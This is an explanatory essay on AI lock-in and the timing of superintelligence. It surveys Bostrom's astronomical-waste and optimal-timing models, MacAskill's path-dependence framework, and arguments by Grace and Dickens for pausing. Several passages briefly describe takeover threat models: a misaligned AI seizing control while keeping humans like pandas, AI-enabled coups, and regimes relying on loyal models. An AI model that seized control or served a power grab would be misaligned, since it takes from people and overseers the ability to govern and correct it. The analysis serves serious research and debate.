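# Haste in the AI Transition and the Risk of Locking In Poor Values for the Long-Term Future

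## What lock-in means and why the speed of AI bears on it

In the study of humanity's long-term future, lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of the world, such as the values of whoever holds power. Several philosophers and AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause lock-in within decades. Some of them argue that the sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time people have to improve their values and institutions beforehand, and the more likely a flawed lock-in becomes, in which civilisation survives and perhaps spreads to other stars but remains much worse than it could have been. Critics reply that delay would seriously harm people alive today, that a surviving civilisation would probably develop good values anyway, or that a slower transition could leave worse people in charge.

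Behind this dispute lies an older question about what humanity loses by waiting.

### What a delay costs

An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars, which today streams into empty space, to support people with good lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives fail to come about for each moment that humanity has not yet settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

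The estimate takes the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around a single star with advanced nanotechnology could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If a computer can run a conscious human mind, as Bostrom supposes, the number of minds that the supercluster could support at one time is

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each life lasts about a century, a century of delay forgoes some 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person. Ten billion around each star would make a population of 10²³, and delay would still forgo more than ten trillion potential lives per second. The exact numbers matter little to the argument as long as they are huge.

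Taken alone, they seem to justify moving as fast as possible. If bringing settlement forward by one second adds ten trillion worthwhile lives, hardly any other good deed could do as much good. A person doesn't have to be a utilitarian to see the appeal of this argument, only to believe that someone's welfare matters no less because many others are also happy or because that person lives later. The conclusion is the same under a richer idea of welfare that includes friendship, character or art.

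Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades. A delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of such a future, whereas never settling space would lose all of it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future would last a billion years at a constant level of value. Lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten million years, which is one per cent of the total. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", and he concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

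That ranking depends on an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on present choices. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, nobody loses anything when a possible person never exists. Speed can still matter a great deal, because fast technological progress might bring treatments for ageing in time for people now alive, who could then live to enjoy the benefits of settling space. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk that existing people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them. Bostrom did not claim to know the result of that comparison.

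### Survival in a poor state

The calculation in *Astronomical Waste* treats futures in which space is settled as much alike. Bostrom assumed that the lives in them would be worth living, reasoning that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could also provide at least minimally decent conditions. But a civilisation able to provide good conditions may not want to, and a life barely worth living is far worse than the best life it could provide. A civilisation could therefore settle space without delay and still lose most of the value it could have achieved.

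Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that either destroys intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. The second can happen no matter how many people survive. In later work, Bostrom called one version of it "flawed realisation", in which humanity acquires the full range of advanced technology, uses it in ways that yield only a small part of the value within reach, and never recovers. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, describes several catastrophes without extinction. In one, the world falls permanently under a totalitarian regime. In another, an AI with goals at odds with human ones takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, as humans have done with giant pandas.

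Bostrom derived a rule of thumb called Maxipok from the same concept. It tells anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives clear guidance if almost all futures are either very good or nearly worthless, an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi dispute. It gives much less guidance if many futures fall in between, because a civilisation that realised half of its potential might well count as OK, and Maxipok would then give no reason to work for a better one. Flawed lock-in is therefore a wider idea than flawed realisation, since it includes futures that lose a large share of their possible value as well as those that lose nearly all of it.

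### Speeding up and changing course

The philosopher Nicholas Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), provides a vocabulary for such in-between cases. Beckstead pictures the world's development as a set of graphs, with time on the horizontal axis and such things as wealth, happiness, technology and how well things are going overall on the vertical axes. Some actions speed up development, so that the world moves along the same curves a little sooner. Others change the curves themselves, and Beckstead calls these trajectory changes.

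Thomas Edison's light bulb illustrates the first kind of effect. Had Edison not invented it, someone else would have done so later, and the world today would look much the same. The United States Constitution illustrates the second. The men who wrote it could easily have produced a different document, and the one they produced still shapes government policy and is hard to amend. Social scientists speak of path dependence when an early accident closes off alternatives in this way. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which suited typewriters and survived because so many people had learned to use it. Beckstead is interested in effects that last far longer than a keyboard layout.

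Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, but Beckstead points out that smaller changes can also improve the whole future by some fraction. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might do so. This extends Bostrom's comparison. On the simplified arithmetic above, making every year of a billion-year future one per cent better would be worth ten million years of delay, the same as a one-point cut in the risk of losing everything. The argument for avoiding extinction may therefore also support patience about values, provided that the improvement lasts.

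Beckstead accepts that later generations can usually correct the present one's mistakes. Values are an exception, because people who have inherited different norms may not agree that anything needs correcting. Beckstead is more cautious about whether anyone can deliberately bring about a trajectory change. Nobody could have foreseen the lasting influence of Jesus's life. The framers of the Constitution could at least have known that their decisions might matter for a long time, but they would have found it hard to predict which provisions would do the most good.

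### Defining lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most widely used definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form is notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterwards, because only a much narrower set of possibilities still has more than a trivial probability.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman pay particular attention to global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. They still count this as lock-in if it eventually ends, for example on contact with a more powerful alien civilisation, provided it has lasted for at least millions of years and has substantially affected how valuable the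 long-run future is.

The definition refers to probabilities rather than to what people are able to change. It therefore covers rulers who could reform their society at any time but never want to. These are among the central cases for MacAskill, who uses the definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another Forethought publication. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) leaves them out, because it requires that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. The probabilistic definition also covers human extinction, and the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions if this made worldwide coordination permanently impossible. Society can keep changing after a lock-in, as long as the changes stay within the narrower range.

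The definition is neutral, and lock-in can be good. People might want to protect some basic human rights for a very long time, or to keep democratic voting as the one route by which other things can change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their wording does not distinguish a rash decision to fix someone's current best guess about society from the settled outlook of a thoughtful civilisation that remains open to argument. Both reduce uncertainty, but only the first looks like the danger that critics of haste have in mind, so the argument depends heavily on the word "flawed".

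"Notable" and "significantly" have no exact threshold either. MacAskill therefore treats lock-in as a strong form of something that comes in degrees, persistent path-dependence, and sets three conditions for it:

1. The effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
2. It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that this is long.
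3. It changes the value that one should expect of future civilisation, even in the very distant future.

MacAskill uses the conditions to answer the objection that, extinction aside, the effects of present actions will "wash out" over long periods. The light bulb fails the first condition because someone would have invented it anyway, and a fashion fails the second. An event might permanently change the course of history and still fail the third, if nobody could tell whether the new course was likely to be better or worse.

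To see how the conditions fit together, suppose that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field) arrives, does what its makers intend, and makes either the United States or China the world's dominant power. Either country could have led, so the first condition holds. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but the values of the far future might still depend on which country was ahead at the decisive moment. If they do, the second condition holds too. The third requires a judgement that one of these futures is better in expectation than the other. MacAskill does not say which is better, but people who feel entitled to judge a civilisation run by AI worse than one run by humans have no obvious reason to refuse to judge between human-run civilisations.

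### Why speed matters, and how fast AI is moving

Past rulers could not impose their wishes on the future for long because they died, they could not determine the next generation's values, and their institutions gradually changed after them. Whether AI would remove these limits is a separate question. If it would, faster AI development would leave people less time before that happens.

MacAskill expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and so speeds up its own progress and that of other technology. The world would then go through many of the relevant inventions and political choices in years or decades. The choices MacAskill and Assadi list include whether to create a permanent world government, what legal rights digital beings should have, and who may claim resources beyond Earth. Decisions that might otherwise have been spread over centuries would be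 made by one or a few generations, based on whatever values they happened to hold, and could quickly rule out other futures.

MacAskill and Assadi therefore treat the timing of lock-in as something people can influence. International agreements could postpone AGI and give humanity longer to deliberate. A temporary ban on acquiring resources in space would be narrower, since it would delay one irreversible decision while AI development continued.

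AI is already improving fast enough to make lock-in a practical concern. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every four months on METR's original set of tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in a November 2026 update, which added far longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached about 12 hours on software tasks early in 2026, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence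 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own help with the research. Progress is slower where answers are hard to check. In METR's November tests, Newsroom America reported, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If that gap persists, AI will hasten decisions that could lock in values before it can help much in working out which values are worth keeping.

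## The case for going slower for the sake of values

Most people who want to slow AI down fear that it could wipe out humanity. In a 2024 post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace set that danger aside, asked whether maximum speed would be wise, and suspected it would not. The direction AI takes at first probably affects where it ends up, because the systems people build now shape the ones they build next. If the first AI with roughly human abilities were a brain emulation (a detailed computer copy of a human brain), Grace would expect events to unfold quite differently than if it were a language model like GPT.

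Many futures may therefore still be open, some of them much better than others. Grace wrote that people who put speed before care are asking to take "the first future to which there is a path", and compared the present to a rare plateau from which humanity could climb very different hills. The post doesn't explain how going slower would lead to a better future. For that explanation, the case relies mainly on the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse and the writer Michael Dickens.

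### The argument in four premises

The lock-in case for slowing has four premises, each open to a different challenge.

1. The transition to advanced AI will probably lock in some values or institutions. Whether it will depends on whether anyone can make values last for cosmic periods of time, and how soon.
2. The values and institutions that might win out differ greatly in how good a future they would produce. This matters less if a surviving civilisation would come to good values anyway.
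3. Haste makes a poor outcome more likely. Critics can ask whether people would use more time to improve their values, and whether delay might itself lock in something worse.
4. The expected loss from a worse outcome is greater than the cost of delay. To test this, one has to estimate both, and choose between an impersonal and a person-affecting view.

If all four are true, AI should go slower even if it poses no risk of extinction. None of the first three has to be certain. A modest chance of lock-in could be enough if good outcomes would be far better than bad ones and delay would do little harm.

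### Postponing many decisions at once

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists several ways to keep humanity's options open. Most, like a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, deal with one kind of decision. Countries could also make major new laws expire unless legislators renew them. Slowing the intelligence explosion would have a broader effect, because it would delay "many pivotal moments all at once" and give people and institutions more time to understand and react to each one. It also wouldn't require anyone to know beforehand which decision would matter most.

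MacAskill offers this as an idea to investigate and warns that some of the listed proposals may do harm. The obvious obstacle is that a country that slows down may fear that a rival will leap ahead. MacAskill is still somewhat hopeful, because leaders in both the United States and China have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months. Change on that scale could overturn the order that keeps them in power.

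*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (Dickens, 2026) considers the dangers that would remain if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. These include coups by people who control powerful AI, cruelty to AI systems that can suffer, a gradual loss of human influence, and moral error. Dickens thinks that mishandling even one of them could make the future catastrophically bad. Work on a single problem is therefore less valuable than it looks, whereas a pause gives people more time to work on all of them.

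Suppose, for illustration, that there are five such problems, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Guaranteeing a solution to one would raise this only to 41 per cent, while improving the odds on each to 90 per cent would raise it to 59 per cent.

However, the problems may not be so separate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect success on some to correlate with success on others. A society that used AI to reason better would probably make fewer mistakes of every kind, and one that handled the most important problems well could correct many of its other errors later. If so, better collective reasoning might provide part of the benefit Dickens hopes to get from a pause.

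AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, finds that they mostly ignore these other dangers, apart from a "weak effort" by Anthropic on a few topics such as AI welfare. If companies can be trusted to solve alignment on their own, a pause therefore looks more useful for the neglected problems than for alignment. Dickens admits that a pause might also achieve less for those problems, since most people don't care much about AI welfare and might not use the extra time to think about it.

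### Who gives the orders

Dickens sees a dilemma in the plan to build an aligned superintelligence first and then ask it to solve everything else. Such an AI either has values that nobody can change or is corrigible, which means that it does what its operators say and lets them alter its goals. If its values can't be changed, people would have to get moral philosophy right before they built it. If it is corrigible, the values of the future are left to whoever gives it orders. Its operators could take their time and reflect with its help, but the first person to get hold of it could use it to take over the world.

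MacAskill describes how a company or government could acquire this power without intending to. Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whom it should obey, or what written constitution it should follow. The most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decisions, including when the constitution is unclear or needs amending. If superintelligent AI soon did more than 99 per cent of the work in the economy, the board might find that it controlled the world. The board would then decide for itself whether to give that power away.

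A commenter on Dickens's essay objected that developers could take a middle course and build an AI that refuses to help anyone seize power but accepts new values when many different parties have approved them through a legitimate process. Dickens answered that such an AI would still have some permanent values, and that a small mistake in specifying them could trap humanity in a bad or mediocre future. The dilemma does leave out this possibility, but developers would need to work out the design, and agree on what makes a process legitimate, before someone deployed a simpler AI that just follows orders. The commenter also favoured a pause or at least a significant slowdown.

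Some opportunities might disappear before superintelligence could help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that less capable AI might already be enough for a group to seize control of a country or an AI company, and that the group would then own whatever more powerful AI came later. They also note that bargains are easiest while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, so both have reason to agree now to share, but once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason.

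### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort now grows by under 5 per cent a year. The total thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times faster than the total humans do, so research should accelerate sharply once the two are comparable.

To show what this would be like, they imagine the hundred years after 1925 compressed into ten. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The European empires break up, and 30 new states write constitutions within a year. It takes less than eight months to found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part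 in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led the government to take a very different and far riskier course.

Acceleration is a problem because it would speed up technology but not human learning, conversation or most institutional timetables. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the last century with its technology arriving on schedule but everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

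Decisions made under such pressure are especially worrying when they are hard to undo. Voting rules are a modest present-day example. Researchers have long known of better methods than plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Major institutions have hardly used this research, and MacAskill explains in the Forethought essay that a new method would shift the balance of power. If the founders of a world government chose its voting rules in a hurry, those rules might be just as hard to replace, and there would be no competing state to show that another system works better.

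The thought experiment makes it plausible that people would decide badly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that such rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They conclude that governments should prepare, for instance by designing institutions early and learning to use AI advisers. A reader could accept everything they say about haste and still prefer preparation to a slowdown.

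### Races that leave one group in charge

Competition may reward companies and countries with lower ethical standards. A company that skips safety checks can overtake a more careful one, and a country that gives digital minds no legal protection can grow faster than one that protects them. More scrupulous competitors may then lower their own standards to keep up.

A small lead could also become decisive. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which growth itself speeds up, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t²). Two groups follow this same curve, but one is a single unit of time ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of

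e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, with size e^t, the same head start would keep the ratio at about 2.7 for ever. The example illustrates what accelerating growth could do and isn't a forecast of it.

The leader might be a dictator. Dictators today rely on soldiers, police and officials who might desert them, but one with an army of loyal robots would need far fewer human supporters. Democracies would be at risk too, because governments might no longer depend on their citizens to work or fight. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, adds that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so their values might be worse than those of a person chosen at random. How long those values lasted would depend partly on whether AI could enforce a ruler's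 wishes indefinitely. Slowing down would reduce this danger only if it also restrained less scrupulous competitors.

### Values, rights and territory decided by default

Haste could also settle some questions, such as what moral outlook AI systems should have, before anyone has properly considered them. MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about ethics and to want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Such an AI might correct itself if it started with a somewhat mistaken way of thinking about morality, whereas an AI given a somewhat mistaken moral view would be more likely to protect that view.

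MacAskill doubts that companies will build AI like this. They probably haven't thought about it, and they want models that give predictable answers, keep to the status quo and avoid controversy. They may also decide against it out of caution, since an AI that acts on its own idea of the good could be harder to control.

The choice of AI's values could matter long before AI governs anything. MacAskill compares a president whose advisers have moral character with one surrounded by cronies and yes-men. If leaders rely on AI advice throughout an intelligence explosion, models trained only to further each user's interests could make leaders' decisions more selfish. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime that liked the result could save one loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They also expect customers to favour honest and truthful AI, which gives companies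 a commercial reason to get at least some values right.

The rights of digital minds could affect even more lives. MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, because they could reproduce much faster than humans and travel between stars far more easily. Yet nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and companies that own AI systems can profit by training them to prefer servitude or to deny that they have feelings.

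MacAskill and Moorhouse compare owning digital minds to chicken farming. Breeders have developed meat chickens that grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, and factory farms kill more than 70 billion a year. The birds have no say in how they are bred or killed. If people became used to owning digital minds in the same way, they might not want to give up the benefits later.

Giving AI rights too hastily could also be a mistake. If every running copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest. MacAskill admits he has no good answer to how humans and digital beings should live together, which is a reason to avoid permanent rules for now.

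Control of resources in space might become permanent even without a law to entrench it. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that these resources will go to whoever seizes them first, a rule the Forethought essay calls "seizers keepers". On a smaller scale, Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and the modern state still owes much of its power to that land. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country or company to harness a large share of it could outgrow all the others without a war.

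MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's energy output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy within reach, to 99 per cent of the speed of light. If star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, which MacAskill considers more likely than not, the first owners could keep them indefinitely.

Leaders may have only a few years between realising that widespread space settlement is coming and seeing it begin. A slower intelligence explosion would lengthen that period, but so would a temporary agreement not to claim anything in space. The space race therefore strengthens the case for slowing AI only to the extent that such an agreement would be harder to reach or enforce than a slowdown.

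### A strong and a modest version

Some people who worry about flawed lock-in think it is a greater danger than extinction. Others claim only that the risk of flawed lock-in is reason enough to slow AI down.

MacAskill comes closest to the strong version. *Better Futures* multiplies two quantities to estimate the value of the future. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or an AI takeover. Flourishing is how good the future would be on average if it does, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to MacAskill's own views, are 80 per cent for Surviving and 10 per cent for Flourishing. Making survival certain would then gain

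(1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain

0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72,

which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as guaranteeing survival. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accordingly writes that more is at stake in flourishing than in survival.

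This doesn't quite mean that flawed lock-in is worse than extinction. The 72 per cent covers every way a surviving civilisation might fall short, including failures unrelated to lock-in and others that no amount of time would fix. It also measures the possible gain without accounting for how much of it anyone knows how to achieve. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection and concludes only that improving the future is "in the same ballpark of priority" as securing survival.

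MacAskill makes a similar comparison in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which is addressed to the effective altruism movement. He holds that the problems of advanced AI other than technical alignment and biological threats are together at least as important as those two. These other problems include AI-assisted coups, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space, so this comparison also covers more than lock-in.

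Grace and Dickens make a modest version of this case. Grace says only that it might be worth putting care before speed even if there were no risk of extinction. Dickens thinks a pause would be the best answer to post-alignment problems, but is less sure that campaigning for one is the best use of effort, because a worldwide pause would be hard to achieve.

Others want to slow down on broader grounds and, unlike Grace, do not set extinction aside. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first principle of a deal with China should be to "buy time" and avoid an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

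A person can accept either version without the other. Someone who fears extinction far more than flawed lock-in could want to slow AI for the sake of better values, if delay does little harm. Someone who accepts the strong version could want AI to keep advancing for now. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) was surprised that MacAskill prefers a pause after AI reaches human level to an immediate one. The participant argued that waiting would waste early opportunities, such as the chance to make the first human-level AI systems competent and critical moral advisers. A reply tentatively suggested that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with the work. Both writers thought that an international pause could be worth having. People who put speed first dispute this.

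## The case for speed and the costs of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, a delay would deprive many of these people of a much longer life. Delay would also waste resources in space that no later generation could recover, and leave humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as nuclear war. People who favour speed often mention these harms together, but an argument based on one of them may not persuade someone who cares about another.

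### Three costs of waiting

About 62 million people die each year. AI wouldn't prevent all of these deaths, and new treatments would take time to reach everyone, but people who died during a delay would lose whatever extra years AI could have given them. This loss matters most on a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view each death is just as bad, but the people alive today are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live. Bostrom, in his new paper, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett both rely mainly on these deaths to argue for speed.

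During a delay, starlight goes unused and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. As Bostrom argued in 2003, a delay of years or decades would lose only a tiny share of all cosmic resources. This loss hardly affects anyone now alive, so it matters mainly to people who take an impersonal view or value growth for its own sake.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that emerged in 2022, appeals to growth on this scale. In its founding texts, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author called Bayeslord argued that thermodynamics favours systems that capture and use more energy. They wanted civilisation to follow this tendency and spread through the universe, and they didn't mind if intelligence left its biological form behind. They did not calculate what each year of delay would waste. Their argument also doesn't answer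 the worry about locking in poor values, because a civilisation could harness ever more energy and still treat most of its members badly.

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people now living and ruin humanity's prospects, so these risks matter whether one gives priority to present people or to the long-term future. A well-designed superintelligence might help prevent both catastrophes. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the danger for a while.

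Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom also cites, gives a rule for when to stop waiting. If dangers other than AI had, for example, a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, another year's wait would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a safe transition to superintelligence by more than 0.1 per cent of its current level. Someone worried about flawed lock-in could apply the same rule to the chance of a transition that is both safe and guided by good values. Exposure to other dangers is therefore the drawback of delay most likely to persuade a person with an impersonal view to hurry.

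### A risky operation

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom left open whether speed or caution would be better for people who already exist. He makes that comparison in the 2026 paper, where he likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will die, and if it succeeds the patient will have many more good years. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often compare to building superintelligence, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

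The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and half the world's people are younger than about 30. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. This gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

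If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. To allow for differences in how good life is, Bostrom gives a more general condition:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after it. If life became both longer and twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent.

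The 97 per cent limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Even that is far more risk than most people would accept from a new technology. But the condition only shows when launching would increase expected years of life. Bostrom does not present it as a test of whether launching would be right.

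### How long to wait

Few people who want to slow AI down want to stop it for ever, so the best time to launch matters more to this dispute than the choice between now and never. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. The wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

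t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk if the launch took place today and r is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers it. If the formula gives zero or less, the model recommends launching at once.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait cuts the risk by two percentage points, which raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative gain of 2.5 per cent. But about 2.5 per cent of people now alive would die during that year. The gain and the loss are almost equal, and the model recommends a wait of only eight months. The results for other cases, from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted to the LessWrong forum, follow the same logic:

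| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The posted version has 14.3 years in the top right cell, but the formula gives 31.4, as a commenter noticed.)

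Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. A long wait is also hard to justify if safety barely improves, because people die during the delay and the risk hardly falls.

Bostrom then adds complications, some of which change the results a great deal. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after launch would also be twice as good as life today, it is again best to launch at once. If people value additional years less the more they already have, the best wait is 4.4 years.

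Even in the version with all three adjustments, the best launch date is dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, that date comes after 8.4 years, when launching still carries a 21 per cent chance that everyone dies.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work may not progress at a constant rate. Until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. Under one set of assumptions, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five more years and 2 per cent after that.

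A pause is therefore most useful just before deployment. If the system is five years away and the risk would be 50 per cent today, falling by 5 per cent a year until the system is ready, the best pause in the model lasts 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the earlier stage, the best plan in the model would be to skip those five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years, so superintelligence would arrive 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before using it fully.

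This advice applies better to technical safety than to improving values. Engineers may learn most about a machine once they have it, but nothing in the model implies that governments would design better institutions, or that people would become wiser, in the same 16 months. Someone who wants time for moral and political preparation might prefer to take that time earlier.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date. Bostrom considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, but he suspects it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or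 over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would sacrifice no more than a month.

Better medicine could greatly weaken the case for speed. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence, most of them could expect to survive a long delay. Bostrom estimates that waiting 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today. One commenter on LessWrong objected that Bostrom's paper models such a breakthrough without estimating its likelihood, which could change the conclusion. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far.

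Bostrom warns that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The analysis also takes only a person-affecting view. Bostrom had planned to add an impersonal analysis but left it for future work, which he says in the LessWrong version may never get done.

### What if the values are poor?

In these models a launch either succeeds or kills everyone. Flawed lock-in is a third outcome, which Bostrom's general condition can account for. People who survived under poor values or institutions might have worse lives, which would make q₁ smaller. Bostrom does not work through this case. The following calculation is not from the paper, but it uses the same formula and the same figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

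If life after launch were as good as life now, the limit would be 97 per cent. If it were half as good, the limit would be 1 − 2/35, or about 94 per cent, and if it were a tenth as good, 1 − 10/35, or about 71 per cent. The case for launching would disappear only if life after launch were less than a thirty-fifth as good as life now, as it would be if the 1,400 years were not worth living.

Moderately poor values do little to weaken the case for launching, because the extra years of life make up for them. A person who lives for 1,400 years at half of today's quality still gets 17.5 times as much out of life as someone who lives for 40 years at today's quality. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to those 40, halving the quality of life would make launching worse than not launching, even with no risk of death.

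These figures compare launching now with never launching. Values matter more in choosing when to launch. Suppose a launch today would be perfectly safe but lead to lives half as good as present ones. About 78 per cent of people now alive would survive a ten-year delay at current death rates. For existing people as a group, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the quality of life after launch from 50 to about 63 per cent of today's level. Even on a person-affecting view, people could have good reason to wait for better institutions if these improved quickly and made a large difference to their own lives.

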